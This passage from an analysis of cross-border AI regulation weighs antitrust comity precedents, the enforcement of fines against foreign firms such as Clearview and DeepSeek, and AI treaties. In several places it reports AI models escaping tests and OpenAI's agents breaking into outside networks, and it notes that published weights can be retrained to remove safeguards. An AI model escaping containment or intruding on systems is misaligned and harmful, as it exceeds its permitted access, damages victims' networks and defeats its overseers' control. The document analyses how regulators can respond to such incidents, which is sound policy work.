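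Positive comity lets an authority ask its foreign counterpart to act. The OECD had recommended since 1973 that countries consider such requests sympathetically, and the United States and the EU included the idea in their 1991 cooperation agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice made the first formal request in January 1997 and disclosed it three months later in *Justice Department Asks European Communities to Investigate Possible Anticompetitive Conduct* (1997). The request concerned Amadeus, Europe's dominant computer system for booking flights, owned by Lufthansa, Air France and Iberia. Its American rival Sabre had complained that the airlines were withholding fare information and functions from competing systems. The Department sent the European Commission its concerns and a summary of its findings so far.

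Sabre waited more than three years for a result. In September 1999 Amadeus announced that the Commission had found that it committed no infringement and intended to close a 28-month investigation (Hospitality Net, *European Commission Rejects American Airlines / Sabre Complaint Against Amadeus*, 1999). The Commission continued a related case against Air France, which ended in July 2000 when the airline agreed to offer Sabre terms equivalent to those it gave Amadeus. Sabre got part of what it wanted, but the United States had no control over the pace or the outcome.

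In 1998, while that case was under way, the two sides signed a second agreement about when an authority that asks for help should pause its own investigation. The authority should normally pause if the conduct happens mainly in the other side's territory and is aimed mainly at consumers there, and if the other authority promises to investigate properly. The agreement doesn't cover mergers, and it leaves the requesting authority free to restart its own case.

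Few authorities have used positive comity. By 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had counted one formal American referral to the European Commission and none in the other direction. Twenty years later, 86% of the authorities that answered the OECD/ICN survey had never made a request, and 80% had never received one. One authority reported making 17 requests, but the OECD and ICN suspected it had mistakenly included requests within the EU.

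### Why a company would let regulators compare its files

Most antitrust authorities can't send a company's confidential documents abroad without its permission. A company can give permission by signing a waiver for all or some of its files. The survey asked how often authorities obtained waivers and shared business information under them.

| Type of case | In more than 60% of cases | Less often | Never |
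|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 20% | 48% | 33% |
| Cartels | 5% | 47% | 49% |
| Abuse of dominance and similar conduct | 0% | 33% | 67% |

*Source: OECD/ICN. Shares of the authorities that answered; rounding affects some totals.*

Companies that want to merge usually can't complete the deal until several authorities approve it, and every month of waiting costs them money. They also want consistent conditions. If US regulators tell them to sell a factory in Ohio and EU regulators tell them to sell a similar one in Belgium, they may have to sell both, even though selling one would have fixed the problem. If the companies waive confidentiality, the two authorities can compare evidence and agree on a single sale.

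A company suspected of joining a cartel, a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, is in no hurry and has reasons to refuse a waiver. The waiver could give a second authority the evidence for a second fine, help customers sue and, in some countries, help send managers to prison. A company accused of abusing its dominance has similar reasons to refuse, and often gains from delay as well. Google could continue the practice at issue for most of the nearly seven years the Commission took to fine it over Google Shopping. Authorities told OECD/ICN that getting a waiver from the target of an abuse-of-dominance investigation was one of their main difficulties.

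About half of authorities have nevertheless obtained waivers in cartel cases, mainly because of leniency programmes, which let the first cartel member to confess escape a fine. Once a company has confessed in Tokyo, Brussels and Washington, each authority already has its evidence, so the company loses little by agreeing to let them coordinate their searches of the other members' offices.

### Sharing without the company's consent

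Lawyers call an agreement "second-generation" if it lets authorities exchange confidential evidence without a waiver. The EU and Switzerland signed one in 2013. Before the signing, Mamane (2012) explained in *Competition Law Cooperation Agreement EU/Switzerland* that it would allow sharing even against a company's will, unlike the EU's earlier agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The agreement took effect on 1 December 2014, according to *International Cooperation*, a page by the Swiss competition commission (COMCO). It covers only evidence an authority already has in its files.

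Switzerland's similar agreement with Germany took effect in September 2023. Neither authority may pass on what a company revealed in a leniency application or settlement unless the company consents (Fieldfisher, *Germany signs agreement with Swiss competition authorities*). Without this exception, fewer companies would confess. Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand have several such agreements among themselves, and the Nordic countries share one.

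The United States made a more ambitious offer in 1994. The U.S. Congress' *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act* (1994) allows American officials to share evidence they already have with a foreign antitrust authority, and to collect new evidence for it, if the two countries have signed an agreement. The attorney general may still refuse any request, in whole or in part. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Signs Antitrust Assistance Agreement with Australia* (1999) announced the first such agreement, which took effect that November. In January 2021, OECD/ICN reported that the agreement with Australia was still the only one. Five countries, including the United States and Australia, had signed a framework for more agreements in 2020 but had not yet concluded any based on its model text.

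Even close partners often limit how much they cooperate. EUbusiness (2026) reports that authorities will still need companies' consent to share confidential information under the EU–UK agreement, which doesn't require any authority to share information. Only seven authorities told OECD/ICN that they could share confidential information without a waiver outside their regional networks, one more than in 2012, and at least 90% of respondents never did so in any type of case. Second-generation agreements are mostly between countries with close economic ties and similar laws, so there have been few tests of whether sharing continues when governments disagree.

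An AI regulator couldn't use these agreements as they stand. Evidence shared between the EU and Britain may be used only to enforce competition law unless the authority that sent it agrees otherwise. White & Case's *Bridging the Channel* notes that the agreement doesn't even cover the two sides' special competition rules for digital markets.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, 1997

In December 1996 Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas, another American aircraft maker, for about $13 billion. Boeing had about 64% of the world market for large passenger jets, McDonnell Douglas had 6%, and Europe's Airbus had the other 30%.

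The FTC closed its investigation on 1 July 1997 by four votes to one. It had found that airlines no longer seriously considered McDonnell Douglas when they bought new jets, so losing it as an independent company would do little harm to competition. The FTC was uneasy about 20-year contracts that made Boeing the exclusive supplier to American, Delta and Continental Airlines, but did not challenge them.

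The European Commission looked at the same market and reached a different conclusion. It thought Boeing was already dominant and that the merger would strengthen its position by adding McDonnell Douglas's existing airline customers and government-funded military research. The exclusive contracts would also keep Airbus from selling to three of the world's largest airlines. In early July, a committee of member-state officials recommended blocking the deal.

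President Clinton then hinted at trade retaliation, and the House of Representatives voted 416 to 2 to condemn the Commission's interference. Several European governments had supported Airbus for decades, so Americans could easily suspect the Commission of protecting it. Europeans could equally suspect that the FTC had been generous to an American exporter and defence supplier.

The two sides used the comity provisions of their 1991 agreement throughout. The Commission asked the FTC in June to take European interests into account, and in July the US Defense and Justice Departments warned the Commission that blocking the merger could harm American defence. The Commission limited its action to passenger aircraft. On 30 July it approved the merger after Boeing promised not to enforce the exclusive contracts, to keep McDonnell Douglas's passenger-jet business in a separate company for ten years,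 and to license some patents from publicly funded research to competitors.

Cooperation helped keep military aircraft out of the dispute, but it didn't change either authority's view of the merger. Boeing ended the conflict by making concessions, because it couldn't safely complete the deal without European approval.

### GE and Honeywell, 2001

The next big deal failed despite concessions. In October 2000 General Electric, which made jet engines, agreed to buy Honeywell, which made cockpit electronics and other aircraft parts, for about $42 billion. The US Justice Department approved the merger in May 2001, on condition that the companies sell Honeywell's military helicopter engine business and let another firm compete to service some of its smaller engines.

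The Commission prohibited the merger on 3 July, the first time the EU had blocked a merger between two American companies that the United States had approved. Some of its objections were conventional. For example, both companies made engines for business jets. Its most controversial argument was about products that didn't compete with each other. GE could sell its engines together with Honeywell's electronics at a discount that competitors with narrower ranges couldn't match. GE also owned one of the world's largest aircraft leasing companies, which could favour planes fitted with GE and Honeywell equipment. The Commission feared that rivals would eventually stop competing.

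American officials saw the discounts as a benefit to airlines. Charles James, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law should protect competition, not competitors. President Bush expressed concern, and American senators warned of damage to relations with Europe. Mario Monti, the commissioner in charge, objected to political pressure on a legal decision. The merger did not go ahead, and the United States did not retaliate.

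In 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, found serious errors in the Commission's reasoning about discounts and leasing. It still upheld the prohibition because the two companies competed directly in some markets. The American critics were therefore partly right, but the judgment came more than four years after the companies had abandoned the merger.

Officials in Washington and Brussels were in close contact during the review. They disagreed about whether low prices now could harm competition later, and the split didn't arise because one side lacked documents that the other had. They continued to work together, and in October 2002 they agreed on best practices for aligning the timing of merger reviews and encouraging waivers. This might reassure a government that mainly wants help with the next case, but it would offer little reassurance to one that wants its partner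 to reach the same decision.

### How rare are such conflicts?

Defenders of cooperation say these two cases are famous because they are unusual. The Commission has received notice of more than 9,000 mergers since 1990 and prohibited about thirty. In 2017, authorities in eight jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and China, approved the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont and worked together to align their conditions. Mexico decided that the American and European conditions had resolved its competition concerns too.

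The totals exaggerate how well cooperation handles conflict, because most mergers are harmless and give authorities nothing to disagree about. OECD/ICN also chose successes as its examples. Difficult cases are a better test, and authorities have often agreed in those too. In 2016 the American oil service companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes abandoned their merger after the US Justice Department sued to block it. European, Brazilian and Australian authorities had worked closely with the Americans on the case. The Justice Department was willing to oppose American companies because American customers would have paid higher prices.

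Agreement between two authorities doesn't guarantee the same result in both countries. When Sabre tried to buy Farelogix, another American supplier of airline software, the US Justice Department and the British authority worked together and both opposed the deal. According to Cornerstone Research's *A Tale of Two Sides*, in 2020 an American court refused the Justice Department's request to block it, and the British authority prohibited it shortly afterwards.

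Governments also share an interest in punishing cartels. OECD's *Competition and international co-operation* counts at least 75 international cartels that authorities punished between 2019 and 2023. A secret price-fixing agreement can hurt buyers in every country where its members sell, so few governments want to defend one in public. Governments are more likely to disagree about a large technology company's business model. The FTC ended its investigation of Google's search results in 2013, four years before the European Commission fined the company. The United States has threatened tariffs after later fines on Google.

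The record largely fits Verdier's view that networks of regulators work best when every country gains. When one government sees harm from a company that the other sees as a national success, cooperation can keep officials talking and narrow the dispute, but each government still makes its own decision.

### A new release and an incident

A frontier developer that needs approval to release a model would have much the same incentives as a merging company. It would want a quick answer and would not want the EU and South Korea to require slightly different tests. It would probably sign a waiver letting the AI Office and the British AI Security Institute compare results, and might even ask them to test the model together.

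None of the five AI laws requires that approval, so developers currently have much less reason to sign. The incentive could still arise in narrower situations. If the Commission restricted a model, its developer would want to show that it had fixed the problem, and a good result from American or British testers could help. A developer that needed an American export licence to supply a model abroad might also want US officials to see European test results.

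After an incident, the developer's incentives are closer to those of a cartel suspect. If Australia asked OpenAI to let the Commission share the company's answers about the agents' break-ins, OpenAI would have good reason to refuse. It may be facing an investigation in Europe, and a waiver could help Australia write a tougher law or bring its own case. Without the waiver, the Commission would have to rely on the AI Act's information gateway, which doesn't require the developer's consent.

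Regulators could change these incentives by adapting the leniency programmes used against cartels. A developer that quickly reported an escaped model and let affected countries share the report could receive a smaller fine. The discount would have to be large enough to encourage reporting but small enough that developers still tried to prevent escapes. Cartel leniency also relies on each member fearing that another will confess first. A developer whose own model escaped has no accomplice who might confess, although a whistleblower or the victim might report the incident first.

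AI also differs from mergers because the Commission can restrict a model only in the EU, and its developer can continue to sell it in the United States. A European merger prohibition usually ends the whole deal, since companies can't easily merge everywhere except Europe. The US government would lose less from a European restriction than it did when GE's merger failed, which might make its reaction milder. But the developer would also have less reason to compromise than Boeing did, especially if Europe were a small part of its business.

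### Which dangers governments are likely to see alike

Home and host governments are most likely to cooperate on dangers that threaten both of them. The clearest example is an AI model that helps people make biological weapons. A disease that a terrorist released in Seoul could reach Los Angeles within days. Any commercial reason the United States had to hide such a danger would be far weaker than its reasons to prevent it.

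| Matter | Interest that both governments share | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Preventing an attack anywhere | Whether to share secret test results; how much risk justifies a delay |
| Criminal cyberattacks | Protecting hospitals, banks and power companies | Who gets a powerful hacking model, and when |
| Models that escape from tests | Avoiding damage to their own networks | Whether to fine the developer or let it fix the problem quietly |
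| Speech and political bias | Little | How far the law may restrict what a model produces |
| Copyright and personal data | Some, where both have similar laws | How much cost to impose on the home state's developers |
| Speed of release | Avoiding a disaster | How much safety to give up for a lead over rival countries |

Cyberattacks are a more mixed case, because governments can fully agree on how dangerous a model is and still compete for it. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever gets it first to repair their own systems, and intelligence services may want to use those weaknesses against others. The American, British and European authorities all took Claude Mythos's hacking ability seriously, but they did not get access to the model at the same time.

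Governments could disagree about how to respond to escaped models once the immediate danger is over. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents affected an American company and the Australian government, so both countries had a reason to want better containment. But a home government might be satisfied if the developer repaired its test environment, while a host government that had learned of the incident from the developer's selective account might want a public investigation and a fine.

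The Justice Department's reported refusal to help French prosecutors with X and Grok suggests that the United States is least likely to help in cases about speech. A host regulator would have a better chance of cooperation if it kept requests about weapons or hacking separate from complaints about a chatbot's opinions, even when both concerned the same model.

### Cases that would settle the question

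The most useful evidence would come from cases in which the home state cooperated to its own disadvantage. If American officials gave the AI Office confidential test results, and the Commission then used them to fine or restrict an American developer, that would strongly support relying on networks of regulators. Several such cases, across different developers and at least one change of administration, would be much harder to attribute to trust between two officials than a single case would.

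American help with a European investigation of Moonshot or DeepSeek would be little evidence that cooperation lasts when governments disagree, because the target would be a Chinese competitor of American developers. A hundred exchanges about testing AI models for biological weapons risks would also be little evidence if officials stopped answering whenever a fine became likely. Regulators should therefore record how many requests they made, what each concerned, how long the answer took and whether the other side refused.

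The Commission's expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could provide the first evidence of whether AI cooperation survives such a disagreement. The Commission could ask American officials what they know about the developers' tests, and the US government could ask the Commission to consider American interests before imposing a penalty. If the Americans kept providing useful evidence even after a fine, AI cooperation would have passed a harder test than most antitrust cooperation has faced. If they stopped helping once the Commission proposed a penalty, host states would know to collect their evidence early and keep enough experts to investigate alone.

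## Can fines and orders bite on a company based abroad?

Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, nearly €100 million in total. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, and it has ignored the fines. Google has thousands of employees and a large advertising business in the EU, so it either pays its fines or fights them in court. This difference has little to do with how well the regulators proved their cases.

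### Why a foreign court won't collect the fine

If a French company owes money to a supplier in Texas, the supplier can win a judgment in Texas and ask a French court to enforce it. Courts enforce foreign judgments fairly readily for private debts, but they generally refuse when a foreign government wants to collect a fine, a tax or some other claim that only a government can make. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825 that the "Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

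English courts follow the same rule. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judge in a case about Kentucky's attempt to seize gambling companies' internet addresses traced the rule to the idea that one state does not recognise another's use of sovereign power inside the first state's territory. The American judge Learned Hand gave a more practical reason in 1929. A court that enforced foreign public laws would have to decide which were acceptable, and that could embarrass its own government.

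Treaties don't solve the problem of enforcing fines abroad. A 2019 Hague convention helps people enforce civil and commercial judgments in other countries, but it excludes administrative matters. The law firm Katten explains in *A Byrne storm is brewing* that a regulator would therefore struggle to use it for a fine.

Two American message boards, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, sued in an American court to stop the British regulator Ofcom from applying the Online Safety Act to them. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case in September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, is immune from such suits. He wrote that the companies were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

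The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but he suggested two reasons it might fail, which Byrne (2026) quotes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. American courts generally won't enforce a judgment that violates the US Constitution, and they are "not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments" even when those judgments don't violate it. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, treats these remarks as a victory, but they don't bind later courts.

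The second reason matters more for AI safety, because a fine for letting a model escape from a test would raise few free speech questions but would still be a penalty payable to a foreign government.

### Judgments between American states

New York's attorney general can pursue a Californian company more easily than Ofcom can, but the law helps less than one might expect. The US Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the judgments of the others, and the Supreme Court held in 1935 that this covers even a judgment for unpaid taxes.

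Penalties may be an exception. States have no constitutional duty to enforce each other's judgments under laws that punish a wrong against the public, which the Supreme Court distinguished in 1892 from laws that compensate a private person. Nevada's highest court relied on this exception in 2011, when it refused to enforce a California judgment that penalised a Nevada company for an illegal billboard in Oakland. A California court could likewise refuse to enforce a $1 million penalty under New York's RAISE Act.

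New York will rarely need another jurisdiction's help to collect fines, because the largest developers have offices and customers in the state and it can collect there. A federal court can also hear many disputes between a state's residents and a company based elsewhere.

Private claims are easier to enforce abroad than public ones. People who sued Clearview under an Illinois law on biometric data obtained a settlement worth 23% of the company, because it did not have enough cash, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. No European regulator has collected anything close to that from Clearview. A host state could therefore give people harmed by a foreign model a right to compensation, as well as fining its developer. If a Belgian hospital won damages for a break-in, a Californian court could enforce the judgment because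 it would not be collecting a penalty for Belgium, though it would first check that the Belgian court had jurisdiction and had treated the developer fairly.

### What a regulator can reach without leaving home

A regulator can most easily enforce a fine against property in its own country. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) describes the British procedure. A company gets at least 28 days to pay. If it doesn't pay, Ofcom can ask a court to confirm the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the company's British assets. When a company has no British assets, Ofcom may need investigators abroad to find out who owns it, since some providers deliberately register in places that require little information.

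A local subsidiary helps only if the law lets the regulator collect the parent's debt from the subsidiary's property. EU antitrust law often does this by holding a parent and its subsidiary jointly liable. An authorised representative is less useful. An English court ruled in 2021 that a person could not sue a company's GDPR representative for the company's own breaches.

Clearview didn't appoint a representative in the EU. The Dutch regulator treated this as a further breach of the GDPR, according to the EDPB, but was no more able to collect a fine for that breach than for the others.

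A regulator can also put pressure on other companies that the foreign one depends on:

- App stores can stop offering its app in the country.
- Internet providers can block its website.
- Payment firms and advertisers can stop doing business with it.
- Cloud companies can refuse to run its model.
- Businesses that have built products on its model can switch to another.

Ofcom needs a court order to impose the second and third of these measures. To get a site blocked, it must also show that the company is still breaching its duties under the act. An unpaid fine isn't enough. A company with no British assets can therefore fix the problem, keep its British users and leave the fine unpaid.

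The fourth measure appears in the proposal by Heim and colleagues, who wanted cloud companies to refuse to deploy unlicensed models and to disable systems that break the rules or get out of control. They warned that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments took part. The measure is also awkward when the cloud company is the developer or its close partner. A European government could order Google to stop hosting a model in its Belgian data centre, but Google could still serve the model to Europeans from Iowa.

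Orders may be easier to enforce against business customers. A German bank could lose its licence for disobeying one, and it can't secretly send its customers' data through a banned American service. A frontier developer that sells mainly to companies would lose most of its European revenue if those companies obeyed an order to stop using its model, even if no internet provider blocked access to it.

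Biometric Update reports that the Dutch authority wanted to hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and that the campaign group noyb asked Austrian prosecutors in October 2025 to bring a criminal case. A conviction could expose executives to arrest if they travelled to Europe. The Commission can't threaten a frontier developer's managers in this way under the AI Act, because the Act's penalties for general-purpose models are fines on companies.

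### Six attempts

The following cases range from companies with nothing in the regulator's country to one with a subsidiary in the same legal system.

| Case | Amount or order | Assets within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview in four EU countries | Almost €100m; orders to stop using people's data and to delete it | None known | Fines unpaid according to noyb in October 2025; database still growing |
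| Clearview in the UK | £7.5m; deletion order | None known | Tribunal upheld jurisdiction in October 2025; Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Order to stop processing Italians' data, January 2025 | None known | App left the Italian app stores; separate promises to the consumer authority in January 2026 |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Suspension of new downloads, February 2025 | A local representative | Company changed its practices; downloads resumed after about ten weeks |
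| OpenAI in Italy | €15m, December 2024 | Subsidiary in Ireland | A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| 4chan in the UK | About £546,000 in several penalties | None | Unpaid; site still available in October 2026 |

Clearview collects pictures of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mostly to police and security agencies. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* reports that France fined it €20 million in October 2022 and ordered it to delete French people's data. Clearview had two months to show it had complied but sent nothing, so France fined it another €5.2 million in April 2023. A French official confirmed at the time that Clearview had paid none of the money, according to TechCrunch's *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again for failing to comply*.

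The Netherlands added a fine of €30.5 million in 2024, which Clearview's chief legal officer called "unenforceable". Clearview's database held about 50 billion images at the time. A year later it held more than 60 billion, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). European law may have kept Clearview from selling to European police, but it didn't stop the company from collecting images of Europeans' faces.

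Britain is the only European country where Clearview went to court. The company first persuaded a lower tribunal that British law didn't apply, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) by the ICO, the data protection regulator that issued the fine. The ICO appealed and won on three of its four grounds. The Upper Tribunal held that the GDPR covers a company abroad if its work is related to someone else's monitoring of people in Britain, according to the court's official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Monitoring can include automatically collecting data for later use, without a person watching.

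Clearview appealed again. The hearing was scheduled for the week of 19 October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*), and the judgment was apparently still pending in early December. As one ground of appeal, Clearview argues that serving foreign government clients takes its work outside British law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). It also told the court that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

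Four years of litigation over the British regulator's fine against Clearview have so far concerned only whether British law applies. Even if the regulator wins on that question, a lower tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. The regulator would then have to collect the fine.

Italy's data protection regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with people's data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January 2025, the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still reach the website, at least at first.

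In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to local law and suspended new downloads on 15 February. The privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and the app returned on 28 April. The Korean regulator had no more DeepSeek property to seize than the Italian one, but DeepSeek wanted to return to the Korean market. DeepSeek later cooperated in Italy too, promising the consumer authority clearer warnings that its chatbot could give false answers.

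OpenAI challenged its Italian fine instead of ignoring it, and had the fine annulled. The regulator had found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told users too little and did not report a data breach to it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period. The annulment is not evidence that a foreign company can avoid a valid fine, because a company based in Milan could have brought the same challenge.

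Britain has collected few of its fines under the Online Safety Act. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of testimony that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave to a parliamentary committee in October 2026. According to that report, companies had paid two of eleven fines. Four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged. (Ofcom had counted 16 fines on six companies when it announced its latest penalties on 4chan, so the two totals must have been counted differently.) Dawes told the committee that if foreign courts got in the way, "we won't be able to recover that money".

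These numbers are a poorer guide to compliance than they seem, because Ofcom fines the companies that refuse to cooperate. Byrne writes that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. The others may not have obeyed in full, but even according to Byrne, who opposes Ofcom, outright defiance is rare. The four sites that left Britain also gave Ofcom part of what it wanted, since British children can no longer open them without a tool that hides their location.

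### What exclusion cannot do

Blocking a service also hurts the people who use it. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks rose at the same time. Few of these programmers had organized their work around AI in 2023, so a ban on a frontier model in late 2026 would disrupt far more.

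Exclusion works badly against a model whose developer has published its weights. DeepSeek's R1 was free to download when Italy acted, and the order did not affect copies on other people's computers. This was acceptable for data protection, even helpful, because someone who runs the model at home sends nothing to China. But it would be a serious safety failure if a published model could help someone make a pathogen, because removing the developer's app from every store in Europe would leave the dangerous copies in place.

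*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, check or restrict models while people use them. Commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users aren't too skilled, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself. Controls operated by cloud companies and other platforms stop working when people run published weights on their own hardware. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its built-in restrictions.

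A developer that sells nothing in a country has no market there to lose. Clearview is the clearest example, because it had already given up its European customers when it was fined. A laboratory that used its most capable model only internally would be in a similar position if it sold nothing else in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic do sell there, so the Commission could threaten their sales of existing products to influence how they test unreleased ones, if the AI Act applies to that testing.

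### When the home government hits back

A developer with a lot to lose in Europe may obey the Commission, but the developer's home government can retaliate against the Commission for enforcing its rules. The United States has tried this several times since September 2025, when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services in the technology used to buy and sell online advertising.

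Reuters reported that the Commission had planned to announce the decision on 1 September but delayed it after Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, raised concerns. At the time, the EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission issued the fine on 5 September. President Trump said the same day that he might try to cancel out such penalties by opening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. His government had not opened one over the fine by the end of the year.

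The next confrontation followed the Commission's €120 million fine on X in December. On 16 December the US trade representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, none of whom had any power to fine an American company. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the EU's rules for online platforms. The other four worked for groups that campaign against hate speech and disinformation.

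American pressure continued in 2026. In March the trade representative opened Section 301 investigations that included the EU, but they concerned excess industrial capacity and forced labour, so they are not evidence of retaliation for a technology fine. In July the Commission fined Google again, this time $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, as The Next Web reports. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government announced in September that it would join Musk's court challenge to the X fine, which is a much more ordinary way to object than a visa ban.

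Tsai's post describes two stronger measures that Congress is considering, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act. They would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them over censorship orders. If either passed, a court might no longer have to dismiss a case like 4chan's. The bills concern speech, but they could plausibly cover an order to change what a chatbot may answer.

The American government has reasons to object beyond protecting its companies' profits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the people he barred had worked to make American platforms suppress American opinions. When a platform applies one set of rules worldwide to satisfy the EU, Americans live with rules that Congress couldn't constitutionally pass. European officials admire this influence, known as the Brussels effect, but American officials see it as a loss of self-government. Their objection is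 strongest in a case like 4chan's, where Britain fined a company with no staff or servers in Britain over material that may be legal in the United States.

It is weaker for Google, which chose to build a large business in Europe. It also has little to do with whether a frontier developer can contain its models.

Britain put up this kind of resistance to the United States as early as 1980, when it passed a law against American antitrust judgments that awarded plaintiffs three times their losses. British courts may not enforce such judgments, and a British company that has paid one can sue to recover part of the money.

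### Has the pressure changed decisions?

The best-documented effect on a particular European case is the four-day delay to the ad-tech fine. The Commission still fined Google, and it opened a new investigation of X over its Grok chatbot in January 2026, a month after the visa bans. It fined Google again in July. That month the EU's highest court also upheld an older €4.1 billion fine on Google over its Android software, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. The AI Office's powers took effect on schedule in August, days after Trump's latest tariff threat.

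It is harder to tell whether the Commission softened its penalties. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, far below the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover. Fear of tariffs could explain the low fines, but they could also be low because the law was new and the companies had broken it for only a short time. The Commission also proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but European companies had wanted that as well. Nobody outside the Commission can say how much American pressure contributed, and there would be even less evidence of its effect on cases that officials quietly decided not to open.

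Smaller economies have given way more openly. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies' digital revenue. Two days later the Canadian government announced that it would drop the tax to restart the talks. South Korea promised in a joint statement that November not to discriminate against American companies in its rules for online platforms. Korea can still enforce an even-handed safety law, but American companies can cite the promise whenever they think a decision singles them out.

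### When market access gives a regulator leverage

A company with few local assets has little reason to pay a fine larger than what it would lose by leaving the country, so raising the maximum fine above that amount makes no difference to it. Suppose a developer has $5 million in a local bank account and expects to earn $10 million in profit a year in the country for the next five years. Ignoring interest, it would lose about $55 million by leaving, and would rationally pay a fine up to that amount. If the regulator fined it $300 million, it would do better to leave, and the regulator would collect at most the $5 million in the bank.

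The EU has much more leverage because frontier developers have large European revenues, growing subsidiaries there, and business customers who would obey an order to stop using a model. A threat of exclusion also works better if the regulator offers a clear way back into the market, as South Korea did with DeepSeek.

Excluding a foreign model can also harm the country that excludes it. A country can exclude a chatbot more easily when its people have several good alternatives. If its hospitals and power companies depend on one American model to find weaknesses in their software, losing that model could leave them exposed to attack. The American government could also restrict exports of the model during a dispute, and the country would then have to worry about losing access. European developers and published models give the EU some protection against this, as long as they are good enough for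 the work.

The home state's attitude affects how much a host state will risk. US courts would probably refuse to collect an AI Act fine even under a friendly president, but such a president would not threaten tariffs over it. The EU can withstand that pressure better than Canada or South Korea because it has a larger economy and can retaliate.

Regulators with less power would do better to start with measures that are easy to maintain and reverse. They could stop new customers from signing up, bar government departments from buying the model, or block its next version until the developer answers their questions. South Korea did roughly this when it suspended new downloads of DeepSeek but let people who already had the app keep using it. This limited the company's growth with little disruption to existing users.

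## Will states accept binding duties to cooperate?

No treaty obliges the United States or China to help a foreign regulator supervise an AI developer. Only one binding treaty sets rules for AI, and it had not taken effect by late October 2026. Governments also have several looser arrangements for testing models or exchanging views. After AI models broke out of tests at American laboratories in 2026, more governments began asking for a firmer arrangement, but the American president told them he would not accept one.

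### What governments have already agreed

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed it, but China and South Korea have not. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June.

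By signing a treaty, a government mainly shows that it intends to join. It takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies. The Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification in late October 2026, by the EU, according to the Dutch government treaty record *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Overheid.nl. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories still have to ratify, at least three of them members.

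Even once in force, the convention would give a regulator little help with a frontier developer. Article 25 requires the parties to cooperate and, "as appropriate", exchange relevant information, including about risks in research and in private companies. It sets no deadline and gives no regulator a right to a particular document. The convention also has wide exemptions. A government need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which a model disabled a hospital's network might meet that condition, but a brief intrusion into a software company's network would be less likely to.

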